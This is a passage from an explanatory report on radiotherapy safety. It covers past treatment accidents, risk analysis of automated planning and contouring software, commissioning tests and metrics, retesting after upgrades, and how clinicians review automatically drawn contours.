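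IRSN also found that staff had not counted the radiation from images taken to check patients' positions as part of the treatment dose. Each daily check gave about 0.15 Gy and each weekly check about 0.2 Gy, which added up to roughly 6 Gy over a course. This affected 397 prostate patients, including those already overdosed because of the wedges. The checks probably did help to aim the beam.

### New York: a plan without its beam shape

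In March 2005 a man with tongue cancer began treatment at St Vincent's Hospital in Manhattan. His plan used a multileaf collimator, a set of movable metal leaves that shape the beam and vary the dose across it. Staff tested the plan on the machine before treatment, and he received the first four fractions correctly. His doctor then asked for a lower dose to his teeth, so a dosimetrist copied the plan and revised it.

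In ICRP's reconstruction, the dosimetrist saved the new version, which required the software to save three things in order: a map of the radiation intended for each part of the beam, a reference image and the instructions for moving the leaves. The software saved the map but failed on the image and displayed an error message with a prompt to save the changes before the program closed. The dosimetrist chose "Yes" and the program froze. The dosimetrist then apparently forced it to close, and the database returned to its last valid state, with the map, part of the image and no instructions for the leaves.

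A few seconds later the dosimetrist opened the plan on another workstation. The software could still calculate and display the new dose because it used the map rather than the leaf instructions, but without those instructions the leaves would not block any of the beam. A physician approved the plan, according to Mijnheer's lecture slides, *Case histories of radiotherapy accidents & clinical consequences*.

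The hospital's rules required staff to test the revised plan on the machine before treatment and a physicist to review it. Nobody ran the test in time, and it is unclear whether a physicist looked at the plan. The treatment console would have shown that the leaves were not in use, but nobody acted on this. The man received 13 Gy on each of three days, a total of 39 Gy to the head and neck. Staff ran the test after the third fraction and discovered the open beam. The man died of his injuries in February 2007, according to Mijnheer.

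The display showed the dose the planner intended, but the machine was set to deliver something else, so checking the displayed dose more carefully would not have helped. A reviewer could have found the problem by looking at the beam's outline, where the leaves were missing. The overdue test revealed the error because it measured what the machine delivered. ICRP suggests that staff may have followed the procedure reliably for new plans but not for changes to existing ones.

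### Glasgow: an old form after a software upgrade

The Beatson Oncology Centre in Glasgow upgraded its record-and-verify system in May 2005 so that staff could transfer treatment settings electronically. Before the upgrade, planners had the software calculate the monitor units for a dose of 1 Gy, and someone multiplied the result by the daily dose. Afterwards, the software calculated the units for the full daily dose. A few techniques stayed on the old manual system, including treatment of the whole brain and spine, which the centre gave only about six times a year.

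In December 2005 a junior planner prepared one of these rare plans for a 15-year-old girl with a brain tumour. The first part of her prescription was 35 Gy in 20 fractions, or 1.75 Gy a day. The planner used the new method for the beams to her head and wrote the results on the old form. A radiographer then multiplied them by the daily dose, as the form required, without knowing that the software had already done so.

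ICRP reports that the planner also used the wrong number of fractions. The software's figure was therefore for 1.67 Gy, which is what 35 Gy divided by 21 would give, rather than 1.75 Gy. The radiographer multiplied that figure by 1.75, so each fraction delivered 1.67 × 1.75 = 2.92 Gy to the patient's head, or 67% too much. She received 19 fractions, a total of 55.5 Gy, which is 58% more than the 35 Gy prescribed for all 20. This explains why some accounts of the accident give 58% and others 67%.

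The centre's rules reserved such a complex plan for a more experienced planner. A senior colleague was available to supervise, but seems mainly to have waited for questions, and the junior planner did not know enough to ask any. The senior planner who checked the calculation missed both mistakes. The centre also had far fewer planning staff than recommended. The girl died nine months after the accident, and Mijnheer thinks the cause was probably the return of her cancer.

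The inquiry named a single wrong entry on a form as the principal cause, according to Reuters' *Paperwork error led to teen's radiation overdose*. This makes the accident sound more isolated than it was. Epstein (2010), in *Resilience Needed, or Just Good Old Testing?*, used the inquiry's evidence to follow all five plans of this type that the centre made after the upgrade:

| Plan | What happened |
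|---|---|
| August 2005 | The planner did not enter the prescribed dose, so the problem did not arise |
| November 2005 | The planner entered the full daily dose, which happened to be 1 Gy, so multiplying by it changed nothing |
| December 2005 | The girl's plan: nobody noticed the error |
| January 2006 | A senior planner saw that the plan and the form used different doses, and corrected the figures |
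| February 2006 | A radiographer's question led a senior planner to look again and find the error |

The planner who corrected the January figures had never planned this type of treatment before and did not know about the change in procedure. Epstein suggests that unfamiliarity helped, because the planner had no routine to follow. One case is weak evidence for that, and the same person could easily have missed the difference on a busier day. The radiographer in February asked only why staff had marked the plan "Rejected", as they did with plans they intended to transfer by hand.

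Epstein argues that realistic trial runs of the new system would have exposed the problem. They might have, but only if they had included the rare treatments still on the old form, because trials of common treatments would have gone smoothly. Epstein also questions whether electronic transfer necessarily makes patients safer. It prevents copying mistakes, but people who copy figures by hand can notice one that looks wrong.

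### Edinburgh: a correct warning overruled

In September 2015, checking software at the Edinburgh Cancer Centre correctly reported that a dose was twice what it should have been. The patient needed 20 Gy to the neck in five fractions, from two opposing beams, but staff delivered 40 Gy. The Scottish Government's official inquiry, *Unintended overexposure of a patient during radiotherapy treatment*, describes how this happened.

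Each fraction should have given 4 Gy at the centre of the neck, 2 Gy from each side. At that depth, 5.5 cm, the dose from a beam is 82.6% of its maximum. The treatment centre's method for finding each beam's maximum dose was to double this percentage to account for both beams, then divide the total dose by the result, which gives 4 ÷ 1.652 = 2.42 Gy. A radiographer forgot to double the percentage and calculated 4 ÷ 0.826 = 4.84 Gy. Each beam therefore delivered 4 Gy to the centre of the neck instead of 2 Gy.

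A second radiographer repeated the calculation at a separate desk, without discussing it, and made the same mistake. Both thought the sum was too simple to need the written instructions. Most patients having radiotherapy to this part of the neck received a single beam from behind, which needs no doubling. Over four years the centre had planned 121 treatments that way and 53 with this two-beam arrangement. The second calculation was a weak check on the first because both radiographers had the same habits and used the same method.

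The checking program, RadCalc, then flagged the dose as 100% too high. Staff assumed that RadCalc was wrong, because the technique required them to enter several values by hand and they thought the program handled the technique badly. One radiographer told the inquiry that it felt as if you had to "make the RadCalc fit the calculation".

They asked a physicist for help. Someone then changed the dose in RadCalc from 2 Gy to 4 Gy for each beam, after which its result matched the manual calculation. The inquiry could not establish who made the change or when. It suggests that the cause may have been the instructions for entering the dose per fraction, which did not specify whether this meant the dose from one beam or both. The centre had revised those instructions a few days before the physicist went on holiday, and the inquiry found no evidence that anyone involved had been retrained.

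The radiographers at the treatment machine could also have noticed the unusually high monitor units. They told investigators that they had probably been concentrating on positioning the patient, whose condition made this difficult.

Staff trusted their own arithmetic over a program that was right, which is the opposite of automation bias. Telling people to be more sceptical of software would not have prevented the accident and might have made it more likely. Staff needed to find out why the two results differed before changing either one. RadCalc's manufacturer told the inquiry that a simpler method, with less manual entry, was available for this technique. Using it might have given staff more reason to believe the warning.

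### Faults in software, settings and supplied data

The clearest software fault in ICRP's collection involved reference images, which radiographers use to check a patient's position. An update to one planning system introduced an error in how it loaded CT slices into graphics memory. Under certain conditions, the software stretched the image along the length of the body. The position could then be wrong by one slice spacing, or sometimes two. With slices 5 mm apart, the maximum spacing in the CHHiP procedure, the error would be 5 to 10 mm, enough to use up most or all of a typical safety margin.

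The manufacturer described the fault in a customer bulletin in 2007. ICRP does not say whether it affected any patients. A hospital testing the update could easily miss a fault like this one, because it appeared only under particular conditions. ICRP therefore wants users and manufacturers to share information about such problems quickly.

In other cases the software or device worked, but a setting or data file was wrong. A radiotherapy machine in Belgium had an automatic interlock that should have prevented treatment when the beam's output drifted. During installation, a technician had apparently widened the permitted range to more than 10% either way and forgotten to change it back. When the output fell, the interlock did not stop treatment, and three patients received doses 12% too low in one afternoon. Staff found the problem through their own measurement the next morning.

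Another hospital received new equipment for giving radiotherapy during surgery. Its physicists noticed that two apparently identical applicators differed by 20% in output when they used the manufacturer's calibration files. The company's engineer told them that their measurements were probably at fault, and they accepted this because they expected the engineer to know better. When they raised the discrepancy again some time later, the company discovered that it had supplied a wrong file. The excess dose extended only 1.5 to 2 mm further into the tissue than intended.

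Responsibility is harder to assign for an accident in Panama in 2000. The hospital's planning system allowed at most four shielding blocks in each beam, but an oncologist wanted five for some patients. Staff avoided the limit by entering several blocks as one. The software accepted the entry without a warning and calculated about twice the correct treatment time. The IAEA reports that the miscalculation affected 28 patients, and that at least five had died from the overdose within a few months of its discovery.

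Doctors had noticed unusually prolonged diarrhoea in some of these patients. The physicists then checked the charts but did not question the computer's calculations. Staff had used the program in an unintended way without testing it, and the program showed no sign that the result was wrong. The IAEA draws lessons for both the hospital and the manufacturer.

| Event | Where the problem lay | Patients treated wrongly |
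|---|---|---|
| North Staffordshire, 1982–91 | Mismatch between a manual correction and the software | 1,045 |
| Panama, 2000 | Mismatch between an untested method and software that gave no warning | 28 |
| Épinal, 2004–05 | User error, made more likely by the labels and training | 24 |
| New York, 2005 | Software failure while saving, then a skipped test | 1 |
| Glasgow, 2006 | Mismatch between new software and an old form | 1 |
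| Stretched reference images, 2007 | Software fault | Not reported |
| Belgian interlock | Wrong setting by an installer | 3 |
| Wrong calibration file | Wrong data from the manufacturer | Number not reported |
| Edinburgh, 2015 | User error, after a correct software warning | 1 |

These cases don't show how often each type of problem occurs, because investigators study accidents that cause serious harm and can study only those that have been discovered.

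### What recalls and device reports can miss

Manufacturers issue recalls and safety notices when they recognise a problem with a product, as with the stretched images. A search for defective products might miss the North Staffordshire and Edinburgh accidents, although software was central to both, because the planning system in North Staffordshire worked as its designers intended and the checking software in Edinburgh was right.

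Staff are more likely to report an obvious breakdown than a wrong result that looks plausible. In the UK government's review of reports from 2009 to 2020, equipment failure was the most common root cause after excluding imaging problems at the treatment machine. Typical examples were server failures, system crashes and lost connections to the treatment machine.

A small number of reports about a contouring, planning or adaptive product is therefore as hard to interpret as a low count in the national incident schemes. The product may rarely fail, or staff may miss its failures, correct them without reporting them, or record them as human error and never contact the manufacturer.

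Contouring errors may be harder to recognise than the dose errors in these accidents. A wrong dose often produces unusual monitor units, but a plan based on a wrong contour can have normal ones. In ASTRO's *Case study 16*, someone typed an extra zero into the planning software, which changed a prescription from 30 Gy to 300 Gy. The oncologist approved the plan, but a physicist noticed the unusually high monitor units and stopped it before treatment. Dose errors have also become harder to spot this way because, according to ICRP, experienced staff can no longer judge the monitor units for a modern plan by eye or with a simple calculation.

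Hospitals and manufacturers can look for unreported failures by re-examining cases that everyone had accepted. IRSN went through the dosimetry files at Épinal after finding the 24th victim and concluded that there were no others. Manufacturers can also compare data from many hospitals, as one company did in 2007 when it reviewed calibration files from European centres and noticed that those from a hospital in Toulouse did not fit the pattern. A physicist there had measured very small beams with a detector that was too large for them, and by then the hospital had treated 145 patients using the wrong data.

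## Assessing and testing a tool before and after it enters use

Before using a tool on patients, a department's staff can list what could go wrong and decide which failures need an extra check. They can then run the tool on scans of the department's former patients and compare its output with their own work. Some of this testing has to continue for as long as the tool is in use, because the software, the scanners and the patients all change.

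### How a risk score works

The usual way to draw up the list is failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA). A task group of the American Association of Physicists in Medicine (AAPM), known as TG-100, recommended it for radiotherapy in 2016. Staff map the process step by step and ask how each step could fail. AAPM's *TG100 Implementation Guide* suggests a table with columns for the failures, their possible causes and their effects. The team then gives each failure three scores from 1 to 10:

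- **Occurrence:** how likely the failure is.
- **Severity:** how much harm it would do if nobody caught it.
- **Detectability:** how likely it is to go unnoticed. Despite the name, a high score means that the failure is hard to detect.

Multiplying the three scores gives the risk priority number, which can range from 1 to 1,000. Some teams act on any failure with a number above 125, the result for one that scores 5 on every scale.

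*A risk assessment of automated treatment planning and recommendations for clinical deployment* (Kisling, Johnson and colleagues, 2019) gives risk scores for the Radiation Planning Assistant, a system developed at MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston, partly for clinics with few staff. The paper covers the system's four-beam plans for cervical cancer. The beams have to meet at the isocentre, the point around which the treatment machine rotates. At the planning scan, staff stick three small markers on the patient's skin, and the software calculates the isocentre from their positions. If there is also a wire on the skin, the software may mistake it for a marker and aim all four beams at the wrong place.

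The team scored this failure 7 for occurrence, 9 for severity and 8 for detectability, giving a risk number of 7 × 9 × 8 = 504. They then rescored it with two added checks. A second algorithm looks for the markers differently, by searching for bright objects that form a triangle, and the system flags the plan if the two results disagree. The plan's paperwork also prompts a person to check the isocentre. These checks lowered the detectability score to 5 and the risk number to 7 × 9 × 5 = 315. The occurrence and severity scores stayed the same, because the checks don't stop the software from choosing the wrong object or make the mistake less harmful. The failure still had the highest risk number on the list, since a stray wire can cause errors in the second algorithm too.

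### Three analyses of the same system

Kisling and colleagues mapped 30 steps, from the planning scan to the physician's approval of the plan. They found 68 possible failures with 113 causes and scored each cause separately. The table lists some of the highest-scoring causes.

| Failure | Cause | Occurrence | Severity | Detectability, without → with checks | Risk number, without → with checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
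| Isocentre in the wrong place | Other objects on the skin | 7 | 9 | 8 → 5 | 504 → 315 |
| Beam opening has the wrong shape | Algorithm error | 10 | 7 | 6 → 4 | 420 → 280 |
| Physician does not review the plan thoroughly | Human error | 3 | 10 | 10 → 10 | 300 → 300 |
| Planning scan covers too small an area | Human error | 5 | 8 | 7 → 6 | 280 → 240 |
| Physician forgets to change the default prescription | Human error | 4 | 9 | 7 → 7 | 252 → 252 |

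With the added checks, the average risk number fell from 91 to 68, and the number of causes scoring 200 or more fell from 15 to 7. The checks mostly dealt with the software's mistakes, so user errors made up more of the remaining risk. The team attributed three of the ten highest-scoring entries to human error before adding the checks and five of the ten afterwards. Eight of the 22 most severe entries had no added check, and seven of those eight were human errors.

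Two of the scores in the table did not change. If a physician wants an unusual dose but leaves the default in place, the prescription looks normal, so comparing it with typical values will not reveal the error. The system also could not detect whether a physician had reviewed the plan properly or just clicked "approve".

A second team at MD Anderson analysed a fuller version of the system that also draws contours. In *Curbing the Errors From Automated Tools Based On An FMEA*, Nealon, Balter and colleagues (2021) listed 290 possible failures over twenty 90-minute meetings, of which 164 also occur in manual planning and 126 were specific to the automated process. The ten failures with the highest risk numbers came from automation bias, other user errors and software errors. The team acted on the 21 failures with risk numbers above 125, mainly by removing unnecessary data entry from the interface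 and improving the training on reviewing the output. When the failures were rescored, the average risk number fell from 56.3 to 33.7 and the highest from 486 to 288.

Five years later, a third team asked what the first two had missed. Nair, Court and colleagues (2026), in *Use of Large Language Models to Enhance Failure Mode and Effects Analysis*, had four language models suggest failures for the same system. The models produced 190 suggestions. After removing duplicates and irrelevant ones, the team had 79 that the earlier analyses did not contain. Only three scored above 125, and all three were about responsibility:

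| Failure | Risk number |
|---|---|
| Staff skip a quality check because they assume it has already been done | 360 |
| Each person silently leaves the review to someone else | 256 |
| Nobody has the job of validating the contours | 192 |

The first of these closely resembles a failure on Nealon's list, in which staff omit a necessary physics check. Nair and colleagues count it as new because they blame unclear roles rather than too much trust in the computer, but the patient would be at the same risk either way. They also showed the top failures to users at two South African centres, who said that their physicists' checks and a final review by an oncologist made these failures less likely. But the users agreed that staff could become complacent if they believed the system had "already checked everything".

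Automation also removes some failures. In *Safety and efficiency of a fully automatic workflow for auto-segmentation in radiotherapy*, Cavus, Bulens and colleagues (2024) studied a Belgian hospital where staff used to send each scan to the contouring software by hand. This could fail in 11 ways. A script that sends the scans automatically eliminated eight of them, including the worst, choosing the wrong scan (risk number 315).

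The team raised the severity of one failure from 4 to 7. The script uses the name of the scan protocol to choose which contouring model to run, so a radiographer who picks the wrong protocol may now also trigger the wrong model. The risk number for this failure is still only 14 because the team considered it rare and easy to spot. Their conclusion that the automated process is safer applies only to moving files, since they did not score errors in the contours themselves.

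### Are the scores more than guesses?

Most of the scores are experts' estimates. Kisling and colleagues had some data from running the software on about 500 scans. They gave an occurrence score of 6 to an algorithm failure that happened twice in those tests. But most of the failures on their list never happened during testing, so the team had to estimate how common they were.

The team also estimated the benefit of its checks. It assumed that a check it judged very effective would still miss 20% of the failures that had previously gone unnoticed, a moderately effective one 50%, and a somewhat effective one 80%. The fall from 504 to 315 was therefore calculated from the team's opinion of its own checks rather than measured. Nealon's improved scores have the same weakness. Only hazard tests, like those described later, could measure the benefit.

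Multiplying the scores can also rank failures in an odd order. In Kisling's analysis without the added checks, a badly placed dose calculation point has a severity of only 4 but a risk number of 240, while an isocentre error caused by markers outside the scanned area has a severity of 9 but a risk number of 216. With the checks in place, a plan that lacks the leaves that shape the beam scores 1 × 9 × 2 = 18, near the bottom of the list, even though missing leaf instructions caused the fatal overdose in New York. The low score may be right for this system, but a department that worked only on the highest numbers would never discuss the failure. Kisling's team avoided this by separately examining every failure with a severity of 9 or 10.

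Scores also depend on who gives them. The language models in Nair's study scored the same 79 failures as the experts, and their average risk number was 110, compared with 36 for the experts. The models rated the failures as more severe and harder to detect. Nobody knows the true values, so it isn't possible to say how far off the experts were, but this is not a reason to prefer the models' scores. Scores from different hospitals are also hard to compare. *Failure modes and effects analysis for clinical implementation of online adaptive radiotherapy* (Balaji, Wegener and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 11 analyses, of which some used 5-point scales and others used different 10-point scales.

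A few departments have compared their lists of possible failures with what happened later. In *Evaluation of failure modes and effect analysis for routine risk assessment*, a study of lung radiotherapy at a UK centre, 13 of 38 actual incidents were missing from the local analysis. In *Re-evaluation of the prospective risk analysis*, Wegener, Käthner and colleagues (2024) revisited a list of 122 possible failures that they had drawn up before starting online adaptive treatment in Würzburg, Germany. Staff recorded 126 irregularities in the first year. Many were on the list, but some were unexpected. For instance, a few accidental clicks could stop the software from updating structures that it derives from other contours.

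The safety measures also introduced new risks. In Würzburg, staff had added a step in which they enter each treated fraction into the record-and-verify system by hand. If they forget, the patient could receive the wrong number of fractions, and this was the second-highest risk on the revised list.

These results suggest that FMEA is better at producing a list of things to check than at measuring risk. The Royal College of Radiologists overlooks this limit when it says that operator error "has been demonstrated" to be one of the biggest causes of error in auto-contouring. Its source, the journal version of Nealon's analysis, records a team's plausible expectations of what would go wrong, not a count of actual errors.

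Counts of real incidents could gradually replace some of the estimates. Kornek, Lotter and colleagues (2024), in *Improving the safety of radiotherapy treatment processes via incident‐driven FMEA feedback loops*, tested a reporting system in which staff could match an incident to one of 23 failures already on the department's list. But even a one-off analysis takes a lot of work. Wegener's team spent about 100 hours on the revision and about as long on preparation. Lack of time and staff is one reason departments use such methods unevenly, according to *An AI-assisted, failure mode-based toolkit for proactive risk management in radiotherapy*.

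### Looking for unsafe actions instead of broken steps

In several of the accidents described earlier, such as the one in North Staffordshire, nothing broke, but the software and the staff's procedures did not fit together. Systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA) looks for this kind of problem. The analysts draw a diagram of who controls what, including people and software, and list every action that one part of the system takes to control another. They then ask four questions about each action. For an oncologist approving a set of automatic contours, the answers might be:

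| Question | Possible unsafe action |
|---|---|
| What if the action doesn't happen? | Nobody approves the contours, and a planner uses the software's draft |
| What if someone does it wrongly? | The oncologist approves a rectum contour that follows the wrong edge |
| What if it happens at the wrong time or in the wrong order? | The oncologist approves the contours while a colleague is still editing them |
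| What if it stops too soon or goes on too long? | The oncologist stops scrolling halfway through the pelvis |

Foote, McClatchy and colleagues (2025), in *Systems‐theoretic process analysis of a CT‐guided online adaptive radiation therapy system*, applied the method at Massachusetts General Hospital in Boston. They listed 119 control actions and 496 ways these could be unsafe. Most involved how staff interacted with the system, and relatively few were failures of the system itself. The most common causes were distraction or forgetting a step (20.1%), rushing (17.2%) and poor training (15.9%). Delays were a more common result than wrongly delivered radiation.

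STPA does not multiply scores, so it avoids the false precision of risk numbers. But 496 unsafe actions were too many to deal with at once, and the team still had to use judgement to shorten the list. They decided that existing checks would catch 257 and concentrated on the other 239. Their main remedies were to use only specially trained staff and to have physicists oversee more of the work. They chose automation least often, partly because the process was already highly automated.

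Hindmarsh, Crowe and colleagues used STPA in *A prospective hazard analysis of real‐time adaptive helical tomotherapy* to study a machine that adapts treatment in real time. They too found risks in the supporting clinical work as well as in delivery. There is no good evidence yet that departments using STPA have fewer errors than those using FMEA. Foote's team could not measure the effect of its remedies because it kept changing the workflow during the study.

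### Two measures of a contour

The next task is commissioning. For contouring software, staff compare its outlines with reference contours that clinicians have drawn and checked. The most common measure is the Dice coefficient, which describes how much two volumes overlap:

Dice = 2 × shared volume ÷ (volume of contour A + volume of contour B)

An overlap score is 1 if the contours are identical and 0 if they don't overlap. The Hausdorff distance measures the worst disagreement between them. It is the largest distance from any point on either surface to the nearest point on the other.

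A simplified rectum contour shows why departments need both. Suppose the reference contour covers 20 slices, 5 mm apart, and is a square of 10 × 10 voxels on each slice. Each voxel is 2 mm wide, and the contour contains 2,000 voxels. One program misses a strip one voxel wide along one side of every slice. Another draws 18 slices perfectly but omits the top two.

| | Thin strip missing | Top two slices missing |
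|---|---|---|
| Voxels in the software's contour | 1,800 | 1,800 |
| Voxels shared with the reference | 1,800 | 1,800 |
| Dice coefficient | 3,600 ÷ 3,800 = 0.95 | 3,600 ÷ 3,800 = 0.95 |
| Hausdorff distance | 2 mm | 10 mm |

The Dice coefficient is the same for both programs. The first program's error is small everywhere, but the second's leaves a centimetre of rectum with no dose limit. Whether that harms the patient depends on how close the missing part is to the beams, which neither measure accounts for.

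Many studies report the 95th percentile of the distances instead of the maximum, so that a few stray points don't dominate the result. This can also hide a real error if it affects less than 5% of the surface. The surface Dice coefficient, which measures how much of the two surfaces agree within a set tolerance, may be more useful. *Automated Contouring and Planning in Radiation Therapy* (Baroudi, Brock and colleagues, 2023) describes a comparison of 13 measures in 49 pelvic cases, in which surface Dice with a tolerance of 1 to 3 mm best predicted whether clinicians would accept a contour.

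Averaging over patients can hide even a complete failure. If a program scores 0.90 in 17 patients and 0 in the eighteenth, its average is still 0.85. *Clinical evaluation and regression test of a commercial deep‐learning auto‐segmentation model* (Barati, Duan and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar case from tests at MD Anderson. The software's average Dice coefficient for organs in the chest was 0.84, but in one of the 18 patients it drew the spinal canal along the chest wall. If nobody had noticed, the optimiser would have protected a strip of chest wall instead of the spinal cord. In another patient, the software labelled a shoulder as the right breast.

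A contour with a low score can also be usable. In *Cross‐anatomical evaluation of a deep‐learning auto‐contouring system*, Endo, Nakamura and colleagues (2026) tested a product at a Japanese hospital on 20 patients for each of six body regions. On head scans, the spinal cord contours had an average Dice coefficient of 0.6 at most, yet three oncologists rated their usability 3.9 out of 4 on average. The likely reason is that the software outlined a longer stretch of the cord than the hospital's staff do. Overall, only 56% of the contours that the oncologists rated as usable had a Dice coefficient above 0.8.

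### What a dose test can show

The next step is to find out whether a contouring error changes the dose. Barati and colleagues kept each patient's original plan and compared the dose inside the software's contour with the dose inside the clinicians'. For the oesophagus, the median difference in mean dose was about 1% of the prescription, but the average difference was 12% and the largest was about 46%. In some patients, the software had left out part of the oesophagus.

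Endo and colleagues used the same method and found that 88% of dose and volume measurements differed by no more than 5%. This is only partly reassuring because planners in both studies had designed the original plans using the clinicians' contours, which gave the real organs the intended protection. The test shows how inaccurate the reported dose would be if a department used the software's contours, but not what would happen if the optimiser designed a plan from them.

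A stricter test is to make a new plan from the unedited automatic contours and then measure the dose to the organs as the clinicians drew them. In the rectum example, the optimiser could send dose through the missing centimetre, and only this test would reveal it. The Royal College of Radiologists recommends making plans from manual, automatic and edited contours and comparing each set of contours on each plan. This takes much longer, which probably explains why many studies use the simpler method.

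### What the Royal College of Radiologists asks for

In the UK, the College's guidance sets out what a department should do before using contouring software on patients. A panel of experts agreed the recommendations, which Mackay, Banfill and Bernstein (2026), in *Royal College of Radiologists Guidance Statements on the Use of Auto-contouring*, and their colleagues later published in a journal. The main requirements are:

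- Test at least 20 local cases for each clinical protocol, using scans that the developer did not use to build the software.
- Combine geometric measures, dose tests and timing with a visual check of the contours.
- Write down the scope of use, including any patients for whom staff should not use the software.
- Keep a list of the errors found and use it to train reviewers.

The College sets no pass mark for the Dice coefficient or any other measure, because experts have not agreed on one. It suggests comparing the software's errors with the normal variation between clinicians. If the software draws targets, the department should also consider whether the safety margins are still large enough.

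Twenty cases are enough to find a common fault but not a rare one. If the software fails in one patient in 20, there is a 36% chance that 20 randomly chosen cases will include no failures. If it fails in one patient in 100, the chance is 82%. Even if the software succeeds in all 20 cases, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 14%, using the usual 95% confidence limit.

The College wants departments to deliberately include difficult cases in their tests, such as very large or very thin patients and those with metal implants or previous surgery. Barati's team chose its test patients at random and acknowledges that the results provide little evidence about unusual anatomy. A tool that passes such a test may still be unsafe for patients with unusual anatomy or implants.

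The scope of use turns the test results into rules for daily work. For the man with prostate cancer, it might look like this:

| Item | Possible rule | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Structures | Prostate, bladder, rectum and femoral heads only | The department has not tested the others |
| Scans | Planning CT with the patient on his back | The software may perform differently on MRI or in another position |
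| Treatment | 60 Gy in 20 fractions | Small errors matter more in treatments with very high daily doses |
| Exclusions | Metal hips and previous prostate surgery | Metal distorts the image, and surgery changes the anatomy |
| Extra care | Gel spacer between the prostate and rectum | Barati and colleagues found that spacers made the contours less accurate |

The College lists artificial hips, pacemakers, previous surgery and scans with an extended field of view as possible exclusions. A department should test such cases before deciding whether to exclude them. If the software works well on patients with metal hips, they need not be excluded, but if it often fails, staff should draw those contours by hand. The department therefore needs to keep a fully manual process available.

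Reviewers can use the list of known errors to see where to look during the daily contour review. At MD Anderson, for example, the list would include oesophagus contours that stop too soon. The College also suggests keeping a set of bad automatic contours for new staff to practise on.

### Testing again after the tool enters use

Software that passed its first tests may later perform differently. A manufacturer can replace the contouring model in an upgrade, or a scanner update can change how the machine reconstructs images. The College warns that even a change in computer hardware or available memory can alter a model's output. The patients may change too, for instance if the department starts to treat more advanced tumours.

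The main safeguard is a fixed library of test cases. Staff keep the scans from the original tests, run them through the software again and compare the new contours with the old ones. The College recommends doing this at least once a year and whenever the imaging system changes.

Barati and colleagues retested their tool after an upgrade in June 2025, in which the manufacturer had changed the models for eight structures, including the prostate and spinal cord. They reran the 75 cases from the original tests and added 20 abdominal cases for organs not previously tested. Average accuracy was stable or slightly better for most organs, but the breast model was still too inaccurate to use. In one case, the upgraded version placed the spinal canal on the chest wall, an error that would have been easy to miss in a table of averages. Barati's team left that case and the misplaced breast out of its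 graphs comparing the two versions, but recommends that departments report such failures separately and tell both the users and the manufacturer.

Rerunning the library can take less work than the original tests. Tomita, Yamauchi and colleagues (2025), in *Proposal for a Method for Assessing the Quality*, ran scans from 109 people through three versions of a commercial product. They first compared the versions, and oncologists then drew reference contours only for organs where the versions differed significantly. This saves the oncologists time but would miss an error that all three versions share, so the method suits checking an upgrade but not commissioning a new tool.

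A fixed library also cannot reveal problems caused by a new scanner or a change in the department's patients. If staff rerun the old scans after the hospital buys a new scanner, the software will probably produce the same contours as before, because neither the software nor the scans have changed. Staff have to add scans from the new scanner, and new cases as the patients change. The College recommends adding cases over time, and for these purposes the new cases matter more than the old ones.

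Departments can't rely on daily review to reveal gradual drift. Suppose the software starts to draw every bladder 1 mm too small after a scanner update. Each contour looks reasonable, and the reviewer sees one patient at a time, with no earlier version for comparison. Anchoring also makes the new outline seem right to the reviewer. The College also describes "review fatigue", in which users get so used to a recurring error that they stop reporting it, even as it becomes more common.

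Staff also need to know which version of the software drew each contour. The software usually stores this information in the image file, but it can disappear when another system copies the file. The College's solution is to archive the original files.

Some problems appear only in routine use, however good the tests are. *Commissioning a standalone adaptive radiotherapy linac in a multi‐vendor environment* reports that dosimetrists set up ordinary plans as adaptive ones several times in the first six months. The department had created many adaptive templates during commissioning, with names beginning "ART". The software listed templates alphabetically, so these came first, and dosimetrists picked them by accident. The department removed the templates and later brought them back with "Adaptive" in place of "ART". Staff found the cause because the department encouraged them to report problems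 and had people review the reports.

Departments can also monitor how much clinicians change the automatic contours, as *Assessment of manual adjustment performed in clinical practice following deep learning contouring* proposes. A sudden increase in editing after an upgrade would be a useful warning. A decrease is harder to interpret, because reviewers make fewer changes both when the software improves and when they stop looking carefully. To find out which has happened, someone has to re-examine a sample of the contours that reviewers accepted without changes.

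## Reviewing automatically drawn contours

Software that has passed every test can still draw a bad contour for a new patient. Departments therefore rely on a clinician to review each contour, ideally before anyone designs a plan from it. A good review is harder to carry out than to describe. In experiments, physicians who corrected faulty contours tended to produce final versions close to the ones they were given.

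### Where to look and in what order

The Royal College of Radiologists wants reviewers to take the structures one at a time, starting with those that matter most for the dose: the targets and the organs close to the PTV. For the man with prostate cancer, the reviewer would begin with the prostate and any part of the seminal vesicles that belongs in the target, go on to the rectum and bladder, and leave the femoral heads until last. The review of each structure might go like this:

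1. Check what the protocol means by the structure. The "heart" contour, for example, covers the heart alone in conventional treatment of the oesophagus but includes the pulmonary artery in high-dose lung treatment.
2. Choose the right window, the display setting that determines which tissue densities appear as distinct shades of grey. On the wrong setting, gas inside the bowel can look like the fat around it, so a contour that leaves out part of the bowel may seem correct.
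3. Scroll through every axial slice (a cross-section of the body), then look at the contour from the side and from the front.
4. Look for the errors that the department found when it tested the software.
5. Correct the contour, or delete it and start again if that would be quicker.

The side and front views reveal errors that are hard to see in cross-section, although reviewers may be tempted to skip them. For example, a rectum contour that stops a centimetre too low can be perfect on every slice where it appears, and the error is easy to miss on the slices above because they have no line to check. The side view shows the contour ending below the top of the rectum.

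The College advises editing a contour only if the change would affect the plan. Whether it would depends on how steeply the dose falls there and on the direction of the error. The dose drops sharply between the prostate and the back of the rectum, so a 3 mm error in the rectum's front wall matters more than the same error on the outer side of a femoral head. An organ contour that is too small leaves tissue unprotected, while one that is too large may lead the optimiser to reduce the target dose for no benefit.

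This advice is sensible but hard to follow, because there is usually no plan yet and reviewers have to predict where the steep dose gradients will be. An experienced prostate oncologist can do that for a standard treatment, but probably less reliably for an unusual one.

### Errors that look right

The College lists the mistakes that contouring software commonly makes. The table gives examples from its list, with a way to look for each.

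| Type of error | Example | How to look for it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong length | A spinal cord or oesophagus contour stops too soon or runs too far | View from the side or front |
| Gaps and fragments | A slice is missing, or a piece lies apart from the organ | Scroll through every slice |
| Similar densities | An oesophagus contour includes part of the air-filled windpipe | Use the correct window |
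| Neighbours that don't fit | The brainstem and spinal cord contours overlap or leave a gap | Display both structures together |
| Distortion by a tumour | A tumour has pushed the oesophagus aside | Slow down wherever the tumour touches an organ |
| Metal | A hip replacement or dental work blurs the scan | Consider drawing the affected slices by hand |
| Unusual anatomy | The patient has a horseshoe kidney, a curved spine or a shortened bowel | Read the patient's history first |
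| Very small structures | An optic nerve contour is a millimetre or two out | Zoom in, since a small shift is a large share of the organ |

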